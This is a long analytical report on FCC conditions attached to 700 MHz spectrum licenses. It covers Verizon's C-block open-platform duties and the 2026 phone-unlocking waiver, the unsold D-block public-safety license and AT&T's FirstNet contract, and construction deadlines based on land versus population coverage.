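A month earlier, Verizon had already dropped the tethering fee for customers on plans with a data allowance, but those on unlimited plans still had to pay. The distinction makes commercial sense because customers with an allowance pay for tethered data anyway, while tethering on an unlimited plan adds traffic without adding revenue. The FCC recorded the new prices in the decree without deciding whether the remaining fee complied with the rule.

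The $1.25 million payment is about 0.04 percent of the C block's discount, which Ford and colleagues estimated at $3.1 billion, but the two amounts measure different things. The discount is at best an estimate of what bidders expected all the open-platform duties to cost over the life of the licenses, and a licensee that never broke the rule would have received it too. The payment settled a single dispute over eleven apps, and the parties did not explain in the decree how they arrived at the amount.

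Comparing the payment with the revenue Verizon was protecting is a better way to judge whether it could deter a carrier. A customer who later complained to the FCC put the tethering fee at $20 a month. At that rate, $1.25 million equals one year's fees from about 5,200 customers, very few for a national carrier. The lawyers' reviews and sworn reports were probably a stronger deterrent than the money, but they ended in 2014.

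### What a customer can prove

The certification process caused trouble in September 2013, when Jeff Jarvis tried to connect his new Nexus 7, a tablet from Google and Asus, to Verizon's 4G network. According to Gretter, Verizon store employees told him that they could not activate it because its identification number was not in Verizon's system. Jarvis then put an active Verizon SIM card from another device in the tablet, which connected normally. Verizon's support account replied that the tablet was not part of its "lineup", and Jarvis complained to the FCC.

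Verizon defended the delay by citing its certification process, which it said generally took four to six weeks and protected the network. It had received the tablet for testing in August. In November it said instead that Google and Asus had asked it to suspend certification until a new version of the operating system was ready. Customers could not activate the tablet until February 13, 2014, nearly six months after its release. AT&T and T-Mobile, which did not have to follow the C-block rule, had SIM cards for it on its release day.

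Google and Asus may have asked for the pause, but that would not explain why Verizon had refused the tablet in September. The rule allows certification, and a device that works may still not meet every technical standard. But a carrier that controls the testing can delay a competitor's product without formally rejecting it, and a customer has little chance of finding out why the tests are taking so long.

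Edward Ryan used an app called FoxFi to connect his laptop to his phone so he could do legal work while commuting. In November 2013, Verizon sent his Motorola phone an update to Google's Android operating system, and FoxFi stopped working. Ryan filed a formal complaint in July 2014 and asked for damages for the hours he could no longer bill. The FCC denied it in May 2019, nearly five years later, although it had promised in 2007 to decide such complaints within 180 days. According to the FCC's *Edward Ryan v. Cellco Partnership d/b/a Verizon Wireless* (2019), an investigation by its staff delayed the case, and Ryan and Verizon then spent nine months in unsuccessful mediation.

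Ryan and Verizon agreed that five parties could have affected FoxFi: Google, Motorola, Verizon, the app's developer and Ryan himself. Ryan could show that FoxFi worked before the update and failed afterward, but to make a prima facie case he also needed evidence that Verizon had made or influenced the change that broke it. He reviewed documents about the update, found no change by Google or Motorola that would explain the failure, and concluded that Verizon must be responsible. The FCC replied that Verizon had not published anything about such a change either, and that Ryan had no expert to support his reading of the documents. Verizon submitted evidence that it had done nothing to block tethering and had not known beforehand that the update would affect FoxFi.

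The FCC was probably right about the cause. FoxFi's developer reported the same problem on AT&T phones made by Samsung, while the app kept working on Verizon phones made by HTC, which points to the phones' software more than to the carrier. But Ryan also said that some people who tried to open FoxFi after the update ended up on a page selling Verizon's own tethering service. The FCC answered that a licensee may offer its preferred applications, which does not explain how those people ended up on that page.

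Ryan's case shows that the shifted burden of proof helps customers little in practice. The burden shifts only after the customer makes a prima facie case, and a phone's owner can see that an app has failed but usually not who caused the failure. Even with documents and answers obtained from Verizon during the case, Ryan could not link the company to the failure. The tethering request of 2011 was easier to prove because Verizon had made it to another company and press reports had revealed it.

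The FCC also interpreted the rule narrowly. A licensee may not interfere with an app, but it does not have to keep the app working or choose an operating system that supports it. Another customer, Alex Nguyen, accused Verizon of interfering with devices and applications and asked for $81 billion in forfeitures. The FCC denied his complaint in August 2019 for lack of evidence and took no action after its own investigation, according to Next TV's *FCC Denies Net Neutrality Complaint Against Verizon Wireless*.

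### From unlocked phones to a 60-day lock

Verizon tried harder to escape the ban on locking phones to one network than any other part of the open-platform condition. The ban is also the easiest part to check, since anyone can test a phone with another carrier's SIM card.

In February 2019, Verizon asked the FCC to declare that the rule already allowed it to lock new phones for 60 days. It argued that a thief is not a "customer" and that a temporary lock does not "prohibit" the use of a phone on other networks. In June, the FCC's Wireless Telecommunications Bureau rejected this reading but granted a waiver with the same effect (*Service Rules for the 698-746, 747-762 and 777-792 MHz Bands*, 2019). Under the waiver, Verizon had to unlock each phone automatically after 60 days, even if the customer had not finished paying for it. Verizon could keep a phone locked only if it had determined within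 those 60 days that the phone was bought fraudulently.

Verizon argued that a 60-day lock would reduce fraud by people who used stolen identities, or their own with no intention of paying, to get phones on credit and resell them. It put its losses at about $190 million in 2018, up from $115 million in 2017. Verizon said the lock would give it time to notice a missed payment or a stolen card, and would make stolen phones less valuable. The bureau accepted Verizon's assurance that only "a tiny fraction" of customers switched carriers in their first 60 days, so it expected the lock to have little effect on competition.

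Public Knowledge, a consumer group, supported this waiver, although it agreed with the bureau that the text of the rule did not allow locks. It later became a leading opponent of the 2026 waiver. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications, wanted a narrower waiver. It suggested that Verizon unlock a phone after the first successful payment, or immediately for long-standing customers. Verizon said it needed the full 60 days, and the FCC decided that exceptions would add complexity without enough benefit. T-Mobile and the Rural Wireless Association, which represents small carriers, opposed any waiver.

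### TracFone and the 2026 waiver

In 2021, Verizon bought TracFone, which sold prepaid service over other companies' networks and had about 20 million customers. TracFone had kept each phone locked for a year. Once Verizon served those customers over C-block frequencies, the unlocking rule from the 2008 auction applied to their phones too, and Verizon agreed to unlock them after 60 days. The FCC made this a condition of the merger, along with details such as how Verizon would notify customers. Verizon had warned the FCC that buyers would resell heavily discounted phones, but no commenter raised concerns about unlocking during the merger review.

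In July 2024, the FCC proposed extending a 60-day rule to every carrier, as the law firm Nelson Mullins explains in *A Bellwether?* (2026). This would have put Verizon on the same footing as its rivals. In May 2025, before the FCC decided, Verizon sought the same footing by asking instead for a waiver of both the rule and the TracFone condition until the agency settled on a policy for the whole industry.

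The FCC's Wireless Bureau granted the waiver on January 12, 2026, in *Service Rules for the 698-746, 747-762 and 777-792 MHz Bands* (2026). Its main reasons were that 60 days was too short to stop fraud, that longer locks would help the police and allow Verizon to keep subsidizing phones, and that Verizon was at a disadvantage because no other national carrier had to follow the rule. Verizon estimated that it had lost 784,703 devices to fraud in 2023, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It also reported that fraud rose by about 55 percent after TracFone moved from a one-year lock to a 60-day lock. In one scheme in the New York area, people activated 18,000 discounted iPhones on $30 plans, made one monthly payment for each and never used them. Resellers later offered the phones for sale.

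That example is hard to explain as anything but trafficking, but the 55 percent figure is less clear. It closely matches a result in a study Verizon had submitted to the FCC, in which the Brattle Group, an economic consultancy, found that the number of TracFone iPhones deactivated after no more than two payments rose by 55.4 percent in 2023. Early deactivation is a sign of fraud but not proof of it. The Rural Wireless Association pointed out that customers also leave for other reasons, such as moving house. The bureau answered that the association had not explained why those reasons would suddenly become more common after the merger. One possible explanation is that unlocking let some customers buy a cheap phone from TracFone and switch to a carrier they preferred as soon as they could. Verizon would lose its subsidy on those phones too, but the rule was meant to make switching easier.

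Verizon's loss figures also raise a question about how much the length of the lock matters.

| Year | Verizon's policy on new phones | Devices Verizon reported lost to fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sold unlocked | About 155,000 |
| 2018 | Sold unlocked | Almost 210,000 |
| 2023 | Locked for 60 days | 784,703 |

Reported losses were almost four times as high in 2023 as in 2018, even though Verizon had introduced a lock in between. The acquisition of TracFone accounts for some of the increase, because prepaid sellers discount their phones heavily and do not check customers' credit. The bureau concluded from the continuing losses that a 60-day lock was too short. The figures fit equally well with Public Knowledge's view that the problem is selling phones below cost or on credit. It noted that AT&T and T-Mobile also reported high rates of fraud despite much longer locks. A good test would compare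 fraud per phone sold across carriers with different lock periods, but the FCC cited no such comparison.

Opponents of the waiver also pointed to Britain and Canada, which ban locked phones. Michael Calabrese of the Open Technology Institute, a policy group that led the opposition, said neither country had reported a surge in phone theft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Verizon's Request for Unlocking Waiver* (2026). The bureau set the comparison aside because the case concerned only Verizon, not a general rule. This answer is weak because other countries' experience bears directly on whether unlocking causes the fraud.

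In return for the waiver, Verizon promised to follow the consumer code of CTIA, the industry's trade association. Under the code, a carrier unlocks a phone on request once the customer has paid it off, and unlocks a prepaid phone within a year of activation. Public Knowledge called the code vague and hard to enforce. The promise also conceded little, because Verizon had already signed the code in 2013. The bureau refused to limit the waiver to 180 days or to prepaid phones.

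Verizon had tightened its rules before the decision. After heavy losses on an iPhone promotion in late 2024 and early 2025, it restricted the kinds of customer activity that counted toward unlocking a TracFone phone. One commenter said this violated the 2019 waiver. The FCC disagreed in a footnote and called the change warranted.

To get a waiver, Verizon had to show special circumstances, and one of those the bureau accepted was that no other national carrier had to follow the rule. But the FCC had deliberately created that inequality in 2007 by attaching the condition to only one block. Any duty attached to a single license puts its holder at a disadvantage against its competitors. If that is a reason to lift the duty, the holder of any such license can later make the same argument.

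### Whether the FCC considered the price

Public Knowledge argued that a waiver would be unfair because Verizon had bought the C block spectrum at a substantial discount, and AT&T had raised the discount in its comments on the 2024 proposal. The FCC bureau replied in one paragraph that the waiver would not give Verizon a "windfall", because Verizon had followed the unlocking rule for 18 years, longer than the initial term of any 700 MHz license. The bureau did not estimate the discount or ask Verizon for any money in return for the waiver.

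The reply has some force, because costs in the distant future count for little in a bid. Suppose that a duty costs the same amount every year forever and that the bidder discounts future costs at 7 percent a year. The share of the total cost that falls in the first 18 years is then

1 − 1/1.07¹⁸ ≈ 0.70

On these assumptions, Verizon had borne about 70 percent of the cost it would have subtracted from its bid. The other 30 percent compensated it for a duty it might no longer have to perform. If the discount was $3.1 billion, that share comes to about $0.9 billion in 2008 values. The amount for unlocking alone would be smaller, because the waiver leaves the rest of the open-platform condition in place and part of the $3.1 billion probably has nothing to do with openness. It would be close to zero if Verizon had expected in 2008 to lose the license or be free of the rule after the first term.

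The count should therefore continue past the initial term, because a company that expects to renew its license will bid for the years after renewal as well. In the same order, the bureau wrote that the rule was costing Verizon hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If so, the waiver is worth a similar amount to the company each year, even though the bureau said it was not a windfall.

### Where the rule stands in December 2026

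The Rural Wireless Association had warned that a waiver for Verizon would lead other carriers to ask for one. The bureau treated this as outside the scope of the case. Less than six weeks later, Appalachian Wireless, a small carrier that leases C-block spectrum from Verizon in rural Kentucky, asked for the same waiver. It said it was too small to absorb losses from fraud. Nobody opposed the request, and the bureau granted it on June 5, 2026, in a second order with the same title, the FCC's *Service Rules for the 698-746, 747-762 and 777-792 MHz Bands* (2026). The bureau added that it would be anomalous to hold a company leasing the spectrum to a rule that no longer applied to the license holder.

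Both waivers last until the FCC decides on an industry-wide approach to unlocking, in a proceeding that has been open since 2024. Brendan Carr, who became the FCC's chairman in 2025, had voted as a commissioner to seek comment on the 60-day proposal. In July 2026, four Republican members of Congress urged him to finish the proceeding and set a deadline by which carriers must unlock phones (Broadband Breakfast, *GOP Lawmakers Want FCC to Require Phone Unlocking*, 2026). By then, Verizon and SpaceX were on opposite sides of the issue (Techdirt, *Corruption Showdown*, 2026). On November 30, the satellite and wireless company EchoStar and five other organizations asked for automatic unlocking after 180 days (Keith, *EchoStar, Consumer Groups Urge FCC to Require Phone Unlocking After 180 Days*, 2026). The proceeding was still open in early December, when a waiver that the FCC described as temporary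 had been in force for almost eleven months.

A bureau chief signed the January waiver, so opponents would have to ask the FCC's commissioners to review it before going to court. The FCC relied on that waiver throughout its June order and did not mention any challenge to it.

For Verizon, most of section 27.16 remains in force:

| Duty under section 27.16 | Status for Verizon |
|---|---|
| Let customers use the devices and applications of their choice | In force |
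| Publish reasonable technical standards | In force |
| Explain a refusal and let the applicant amend the request | In force |
| Justify its conduct once a complainant has made a prima facie case | In force |
| Do not disable features on phones it sells | Probably in force |
| Do not lock phones it sells | Waived |

It is uncertain whether the waiver covers the fifth duty, which appears in the same paragraph as the ban on locks. The bureau waived the "handset unlocking rule" in paragraph (e) and quoted the whole paragraph as that rule, but all its reasons concern locks. The bureau also declined to consider two commenters' requests that the FCC abolish every C-block rule. It therefore probably did not mean to let Verizon disable other features.

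Verizon's network remains open to customers who bring an unlocked phone, but those who buy a phone from Verizon may have to pay it off, or wait up to a year if it is prepaid, before they can use it with another carrier. The waiver covers only phones activated after January 12, 2026, so the 60-day limit on locking still applies to those activated earlier.

The FCC also made a small error in its January 2026 order when it wrote that Verizon "won" nine of the twelve C-block licenses at auction, including Alaska. The bid data show that Triad 700 won Alaska. The bureau's source was its own 2019 order, where the FCC wrote that Verizon "holds" nine licenses. The bid data and the 2019 order can both be correct if Verizon acquired the Alaska license after the auction. The FCC apparently confused what Verizon held by 2019 with what it had won in 2008.

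### Did the condition change the market?

The clearest effect was on locked phones. For years Verizon had to unlock phones that its customers had not finished paying for, while AT&T and T-Mobile largely required full payment first. TracFone shortened its lock from a year to 60 days because of the rule. Verizon spent months seeking a waiver, and when the FCC granted it in 2026, Verizon said it would switch to the industry's code. This suggests that Verizon would not have kept unlocking phones on the same terms without the rule.

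Whether customers were better off overall is less certain. Unlocked phones make it easier to switch carriers, which should push prices down. Broadband Breakfast quotes NCTA, the cable industry's trade association, as saying that unlocking saves billions of dollars. Cable companies have an interest in this claim because they sell mobile service and want to win customers from the large carriers. Verizon argued that the rule made it harder to subsidize phones, which matters most to people who cannot afford one at full price. The FCC did not measure either effect.

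Much of the openness to devices and applications would probably have come without the rule. Verizon had promised before the auction to let outside devices onto its network. AT&T and T-Mobile accepted the Nexus 7 tablet months before Verizon did, although the rule did not apply to them. In 2013, the industry adopted voluntary unlocking standards after the FCC's chairman pressed it to. Selling data by the gigabyte also gave carriers less reason to block apps, because heavy use became a source of revenue.

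The market had also changed since the FCC wrote the C-block rule to limit carriers' power. By 2011, Verizon had to ask Google to remove apps from the Android store, and a Google update had apparently stopped Ryan's app. The rule applies only to licensees and the companies that lease their spectrum, so it gave Ryan no claim against Google or Motorola, even if one of them had disabled his app deliberately.

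The C-block condition made a difference in the tethering case, because without it the FCC would have had a much weaker basis for objecting to Verizon's request. In December 2010, the agency had adopted open-internet rules that were less strict for mobile networks than for fixed ones. According to *Statement of Commissioner Mignon L. Clyburn* (2012), one reason was that the FCC expected Verizon's compliance with the condition to give consumers better access to mobile applications and services. Four months later, Verizon asked for the removal of the tethering apps. Because the FCC had relied on one company's promise to justify asking less of all the others, the condition may have left AT&T and T-Mobile customers with less protection than they would otherwise have had.

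## The D block: the public-safety license that did not sell

The D block carried a much heavier condition than the C block and did not sell in the auction where the C block did. The winner would have had to build a nationwide broadband network for police, firefighters and other emergency workers, on terms negotiated only after the auction. Congress later gave the frequencies to a new federal body, FirstNet, which hired AT&T to build the network.

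### Spectrum without money

In 2007, the FCC set aside 10 MHz for a national public-safety broadband network. The license went to the Public Safety Spectrum Trust, a nonprofit representing police, fire and other emergency services. The Trust's members could not pay for the network, which would cost an estimated $6 billion, according to Internet News' *FCC* (2008).

The start-up Frontline Wireless had proposed that a commercial company pay for the network in return for spectrum. The FCC adopted a modified version of the plan in its *Second Report and Order* (2007). It offered the neighboring 10 MHz, the D block, as a single nationwide license and required the winner to build one network across both blocks. The agency decided against simply encouraging carriers to make such deals because it expected local partnerships to leave large areas unserved and to produce networks that could not easily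 work together.

The winner could have sold commercial service over the Trust's 10 MHz as well as its own 10 MHz, as long as emergency traffic could displace its customers on the Trust's spectrum at any time. On the D block, emergency services would have had priority only in emergencies, and they would have paid for it. Frontline argued that the extra capacity would raise the price of the license.

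In return, the winner would have taken on duties that the FCC had defined only in part:

| Subject | What the FCC fixed before the auction | What it left for later negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 75 percent of the population within four years of February 2009, 95 percent within seven and 99.3 percent within ten, plus major highways and most towns above 3,000 people | Which places the company would build first |
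| Strength | At least 99.7 percent reliability, towers hardened against disasters, and backup power for "an extended period" | Detailed specifications |
| Capacity | Enough to keep emergency traffic from slowing down in a disaster | How much capacity that would take |
| Control | Control by the Trust "to the extent necessary" for public safety | How the two parties would divide decisions |
| Fees | Reasonable rates, which the FCC expected to be below commercial ones | The rates themselves, including those for priority in an emergency |

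The C-block winner, by comparison, had to cover only 75 percent of the population after ten years. The last few percent are the most expensive to cover, because each new tower reaches fewer people. The FCC also expected public-safety fees to recover "only a small portion, if any" of the construction costs, so nearly all the money had to come from commercial customers.

The FCC could cancel the D-block license if the licensee missed a coverage deadline. It also required the winner to put the license, the network and the operating business into separate companies, which would make it harder for a bankruptcy to shut down emergency service. But it did not require a performance bond, a financial guarantee that pays out if a company fails to deliver. It worried that the cost would deter qualified bidders and preferred that the licensee spend its money on construction.

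### Six months to reach a deal

After the auction, the winner and the Trust would have had six months to reach a network-sharing agreement. The FCC would grant the license only after approving that agreement. If the talks failed, the agency could allow more time, decide the disputed terms itself or reject the winner's application. A rejected winner would owe the usual default payment, including any shortfall in the next sale, even if it had negotiated in good faith.

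This gave the Trust a strong bargaining position. If the talks collapsed, the Trust would keep its spectrum and the FCC could look for another partner, while the winning bidder would lose the license and owe money. The winner would therefore have been willing to accept expensive demands to avoid a default. FCC staff would attend the negotiations, and the agency could overrule unreasonable demands, but bidders could not know in advance what it would consider unreasonable.

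Each safeguard against a bad partner made the license riskier to buy, but public-safety groups had good reason to want this leverage. The Association of Public-Safety Communications Officials opposed binding arbitration because it would take control of the spectrum from the public-safety licensee. It preferred that the FCC settle disputes, but warned that even this could force emergency services into a long partnership with a company that had won merely by bidding the most. FCC Commissioner Michael Copps shared their concern. He was "perfectly willing to go back to the drawing board" if the parties could not agree, according to Urgent Communications' *FCC makes bold 700 MHz move*.

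AT&T had warned the FCC that unclear network requirements would make it hard for companies to value the spectrum. Verizon and Frontline, which disagreed about much else, both suggested that public-safety groups publish their requirements well before the auction. The FCC responded with the minimum standards in the table and left the detailed specifications to the negotiations.

### A reserve price without a fallback

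The FCC based the D-block reserve price on a 2006 auction in which comparable licenses covering 10 MHz had sold for $1.75 billion. It suggested that the D-block winner should pay only 75 to 80 percent of such an amount because of the public-safety duties, and arrived at about $1.33 billion. In explaining this reduction of roughly $420 million, the FCC did not estimate what the public-safety features would cost.

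The D block was the only block that the FCC did not promise to re-auction on easier terms if bids fell short of the reserve price. For the A, B and E blocks, those terms would have been coverage targets based on population instead of land area. The FCC declined to change the D block's conditions "based solely on auction results" because it considered the public-safety network too important and the right reserve too hard to estimate. It could still offer the license again on the same terms or reconsider them.

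In the same order, the FCC wrote that if bids did not meet the C-block reserve, that would be sufficient evidence that it had misjudged the costs and benefits of the open-platform condition. It refused to commit to the same conclusion about the D block. This refusal gave D-block bidders less reason to hold back, although they could still hope that the FCC would soften the license terms after a failed sale.

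Frontline folded less than two weeks before bidding began on January 24, 2008, according to RCR Wireless News. Urgent Communications' *700 MHz auction concludes with just one D Block bid* reported that the auction ended after 260 rounds with high bids of $19.6 billion. The D block drew only one bid, $472 million from the chipmaker Qualcomm in the first round, which was about 35 percent of the reserve. The FCC then separated the D block from the other blocks so that it could name their winners and begin licensing them, according to Benton Institute's *D-Block dustup casts questions on Martin, Frontline, Cyren Call*.

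### The lease payment and the inspector general

Suspicion first fell on Cyren Call, a for-profit company that advised the Trust. Its chairman, Morgan O'Brien, had told Frontline in November 2007 that the D-block winner might have to pay about $50 million a year to lease the Trust's spectrum. eWeek's *FCC to Investigate D-Block Auction* reported that public-interest groups asked the FCC to investigate whether this had scared off Frontline's investors and other bidders. RCR Wireless News' *Cyren Call* (2008) reported that O'Brien said anyone who claimed he had "demanded" a payment was lying. FCC Chairman Kevin Martin referred the matter to the agency's inspector general, Kent Nilsson.

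Nilsson cleared Cyren Call in April 2008. He found that O'Brien had given the figure as information, not in bad faith, and that the actual payment could have been lower. He called it "only a drop in one of the many buckets" that worried potential bidders, according to Washington Technology's *IG clears spectrum adviser of allegations*. Internet News quoted him as blaming the failure on "the many layers of uncertainty and risk" and "the growing prospect of high network costs".

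Ten annual lease payments of $50 million, discounted at 7 percent a year, are worth about $350 million at the start, more than four-fifths of the $420 million by which the FCC had reduced the reserve to allow for all the duties together. Frontline heard the figure eight weeks before the auction. But the payments were small compared with the $6 billion cost of the network, and they were open to negotiation, so Nilsson's conclusion that they did not prevent the sale by themselves is reasonable.

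Frontline also worried about capacity. Its engineer Tom Peters told the investigators that a Cyren Call representative had said the network might have to serve nine million other emergency personnel as well as the three to four million first responders. Urgent Communications' *Probe clears Cyren Call in D Block failure* explained that this could leave too little capacity for the paying customers who had to finance the network. Potential bidders also feared the penalty for failed negotiations.

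Frontline's vice chairman, Reed Hundt, told the investigators about another risk. He said Cyren Call wanted to buy capacity wholesale from the D-block winner and resell it to public-safety agencies at a higher price. The Trust's chairman, Harlin McEwen, told RCR Wireless News that Cyren Call had never discussed such a plan with the Trust and that the Trust would not have approved it. Whichever account is right, a bidder in late 2007 could not be sure whether it would sell to the agencies directly or through Cyren Call.

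Much of this evidence comes from companies that had considered bidding and had an interest in blaming the terms, which the FCC was about to reconsider. Still, AT&T and Verizon had complained about unclear requirements in 2007, before the block failed to sell. Harold Feld, whose blog posts had helped start the investigation, also accepted the findings. He wrote on his blog, Wetmachine, that the lease payment had not been a deal breaker and that bidders had many unanswered questions about their liability and business model.

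### Too expensive, too uncertain or overpriced?

The sale may have failed because the reserve price was too high, because the duty cost too much, or because bidders could not tell what the duty would cost. A lower reserve would fix the first problem, lighter duties or a subsidy the second, and clearer terms the third.

Supporters of the partnership wanted the FCC to drop the reserve, without which Qualcomm's bid would have won. But the reserve was low for the frequencies themselves and too high only for a license with these duties attached. It came to $0.47 per MHz-pop for a population of 281 million, while the C block sold for $0.77 and the A block for $1.17. At the C-block price, the D block's 10 MHz would have brought in about $2.2 billion.

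Lowering the reserve price would not have changed the project's economics much either. A winner that paid the reserve and built the network for $6 billion would have spent $7.33 billion in total. At Qualcomm's price, the total would have been $6.47 billion, or 12 percent less. The winner would still have faced the same negotiations, and it might have defaulted rather than build.

The bids show that companies wanted a larger discount for the duties than the FCC had allowed. If a carrier would have paid the C block's price per megahertz for a D block without duties, the duties reduced the block's value to that carrier by more than $800 million, net of the benefit of using the Trust's spectrum. This figure is rough, because a carrier might value each megahertz less in a 10 MHz license than in a 22 MHz one.

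It is harder to tell whether bidders wanted the discount because the duty was expensive or because its cost was uncertain, since either would make them bid less. To see why the difference matters, suppose a company values the license at $2.2 billion without the duty. It will learn in negotiations that the duty costs either $0.5 billion or $2.5 billion, with equal probability.

- If the company learns before the auction that the cost is low, the license is worth 2.2 − 0.5 = $1.7 billion. It meets the reserve of $1.33 billion.
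- If it learns that the cost is high, the duty costs more than the license is worth, and it stays away.
- If it has to bid first and then perform at either cost, the license is worth 2.2 − 1.5 = $0.7 billion on average. It stays away, even though the low cost would have made the purchase worthwhile.

The company could also withdraw after learning that the cost is high and pay a penalty F. In billions of dollars, its expected gain from buying at the reserve price would then be

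½ × (1.7 − 1.33) − ½ × F = ½ × (0.37 − F)

The company bids only if it expects the penalty to be less than $370 million. Under the FCC's rules, the shortfall alone would have come to $858 million if the next sale had brought in only Qualcomm's $472 million. In this example, the timing of the negotiations and the default payment together prevent a sale that better information would have allowed half the time. The other half of the time, the duty is too expensive for clearer terms to help.

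Of the three explanations, uncertainty has the best evidence. Before the auction, carriers warned that they could not value the license. Afterward, potential bidders gave the investigators similar reasons for staying away. The FCC's own rules also left the most important prices and specifications open. The evidence that the duty was also too expensive is weaker for 2008, because nobody had agreed on what the network would include, but the later contract with AT&T supports that explanation.

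### From the D block to FirstNet

In May 2008, the FCC asked for comments on new terms for the partnership. It warned that if it dropped the public-safety condition, Congress might have to help pay for the network. The FCC published another notice in October, but neither notice led to a second auction.

In 2012 Congress settled the matter by creating the First Responder Network Authority (FirstNet) inside the Commerce Department and giving it the D block and the Trust's 10 MHz. In 2013 the FCC dismissed the last petitions about the old partnership as moot. The auctioned license had lost its public-safety duty, as happens when companies bid a duty away, but in this case no company got the spectrum without the duty.

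FirstNet signed a 25-year contract with AT&T in 2017. FirstNet agreed to pay AT&T $6.5 billion over the first five years as the company reached construction milestones, and AT&T said it would spend about $40 billion over the life of the contract. AT&T may use the spectrum for its other customers when emergency services do not need it. AT&T will also pay FirstNet about $18 billion by 2042, according to *Lessons from deadly disasters*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that favors extending FirstNet's authority. FirstNet uses that money to run itself and improve the network.

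| | D-block license, 2008 | AT&T contract, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | 10 MHz, plus secondary use of the Trust's 10 MHz | Use of the combined 20 MHz |
| Length | 10 years, with renewal depending on performance | 25 years |
| Money at the start | Company pays at least $1.33 billion | Government pays $6.5 billion in stages |
| Detailed terms | Negotiated after the company has committed itself | Settled before the company signs |
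| If the parties cannot agree | Company owes a default payment | No contract |

The government's payment suggests that the duty to build the network had been expensive as well as uncertain. In 2008, the FCC expected a company to pay for the spectrum and then build the network with its own money. Nine years later, AT&T received $6.5 billion to build it, although it already had a national network to build on. The comparison is loose, because technology and the value of spectrum had changed, and because AT&T's later payments to FirstNet total more than $6.5 billion before adjusting for timing. But AT&T makes those payments over 25 years and they go back into the program, while an auction winner pays the Treasury at the start.

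FirstNet's early funding came from other spectrum auctions. The public therefore still paid for the network partly with auction revenue, but through an explicit federal payment rather than a lower bid for the D block.

### What AT&T has delivered

Emergency services now have a network, which the D-block auction failed to produce. According to Legis1, AT&T completed the initial five-year construction program, and the FCC renewed FirstNet's spectrum license. Construction has continued since, and in September 2026 FirstNet's board cleared orders for 220 more cell sites (Neenan, 2026, *FirstNet Authority Board Clears Orders for 220 New Cell Sites*).

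The Commerce Department's inspector general found, however, that FirstNet was not sufficiently available during the Maui wildfires of 2023, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Deadline looms for post-9/11 FirstNet reauthorization*. Emergency services also choose whether to subscribe, so a contract that pays for coverage does not ensure that they use it. The inspector general noted that few state and local first responders in the area subscribed. Maui's fire chief, Brad Ventura, has said his department was not using FirstNet devices at the time but is now adopting them.

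In August 2025, the inspector general also published summaries of two investigations, which found that senior FirstNet officials had tried to obstruct his office's audits and that an employee who gave it information had suffered retaliation. FirstNet's leadership changed as a result, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FirstNet Authority Obstructed Audits, Punished Whistleblower, Says Inspector General* (2025). The findings don't concern AT&T's own work, but they make it harder to trust the account of AT&T's performance given by FirstNet, which supervises that work.

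### A contract that outlasts its supervisor

FirstNet's legal authority expires in February 2027. On April 20, 2026, the House passed a bill to extend it through September 2037. The bill would also end FirstNet's status as an "independent" authority and require it to get approval for most of its actions from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. Five board members would need a public-safety background, instead of three. AT&T would have to report any outage to FirstNet within 30 minutes.

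By mid-November 2026, the Senate had neither taken up the House bill nor introduced its own. Mollenkamp reported that senators from both parties were still discussing bill text. The Fraternal Order of Police opposes giving NTIA more control, because FirstNet's board must include first responders but NTIA doesn't have to. The National League of Cities supports the House bill but does not want the changes to disrupt the network's daily work.

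If Congress lets the authority lapse, the contract will run for about 15 more years without the body that manages it. Even the House bill would leave a gap of several years. Buying a duty by contract has this weakness because the government needs a competent buyer for as long as the contractor has to perform. The FCC is a permanent agency that supervises thousands of licenses, although its handling of Verizon's phone locks shows that a permanent regulator can drop a duty too.

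A contract has a clear advantage while the company is building. If the government pays as the work progresses, it can withhold money for work the company has not done. After an auction, the government already has the company's money and can mainly threaten fines or the loss of the license. Canceling the D-block license would have been especially difficult once police departments depended on the network. The FCC saw this problem in 2007, so it gave the Trust a right to buy the network if the licensee lost its license.

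License conditions are easier for outsiders to check than contract terms. Anyone could read the D block's coverage deadlines in the FCC's rules. According to the National Association of Counties' *House Passes FirstNet Reauthorization Bill*, the House bill would require FirstNet to give its contract with AT&T to the leaders of two congressional committees within seven days of a request. If senior members of Congress need a law to be sure of seeing the contract, the public has little chance of judging whether AT&T has kept to it.

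## Construction deadlines in the 700 MHz licenses

Like Verizon, buyers of the A, B and E blocks in the 2008 auction had to build by fixed dates, but their licenses carried neither the open-platform condition nor the public-safety duty. The FCC made these deadlines strict in 2007 and in February 2013 refused to soften them. By October 2013, however, it had postponed the first deadline for the A and B blocks to the end of 2016, mainly because A-block holders could not get suitable phones. In the first round of forfeitures, licensees had to give up licensed territory in only four markets.

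### Why idle licenses worry regulators

A spectrum license is exclusive, so when its holder leaves the frequencies idle, nobody else can use them and people in the license area get no service from them. The holder may be waiting for cheaper equipment or a better resale price, or may want to keep the spectrum from a competitor. Congress therefore requires the FCC to attach performance requirements to the licenses it auctions.

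Idle 700 MHz licenses hurt rural areas in particular, because signals at these frequencies travel far and a carrier can cover rural land with fewer towers than at higher frequencies. In 2013, 1.3 million people in rural areas still had no mobile broadband coverage, according to the FCC's *Promoting Interoperability in the 700 MHz Commercial Spectrum* (2013).

The 2007 rules set different tests for small and large licenses. Holders of A, B and E licenses had to cover 35 percent of the land in their license areas within four years and 70 percent by the end of the ten-year term, not counting government land. The C-block regions were much larger, and the FCC expected their buyers to build regional or national networks. Verizon, which bought C-block licenses, had to cover 40 percent of the population within four years and 75 percent within ten. It had to meet these targets in each "economic area"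 within a region, so it could not use coverage in a distant city to make up for an unserved area. For most licenses, the two deadlines fell in June 2013 and June 2019.

### Counting land or counting people

Suppose a license covers 10,000 square miles and 1 million people. A city of 500 square miles has 800,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are spread evenly over the rest of the land. Each tower covers 50 square miles, and the company builds in the city first.

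| Test | Land the company must cover | Towers | People covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent of population | 250 square miles | 5 | 400,000 |
| 75 percent of population | About 470 square miles | 10 | At least 750,000 |
| 35 percent of land | 3,500 square miles | 70 | About 863,000 |
| 70 percent of land | 7,000 square miles | 140 | About 937,000 |

A company can pass both population tests by building only in the city. To pass the final area test, it needs 14 times as many towers. Each of the 130 towers outside the city reaches only about 1,050 people, compared with 80,000 for each city tower. A real carrier would need more city towers to handle the traffic, which would make both differences smaller.

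The exclusion for government land can also make the area test much easier to meet. If the government owns 4,000 square miles outside the city, the area required for the final test falls from 7,000 to 4,200 square miles, which 84 towers would cover.

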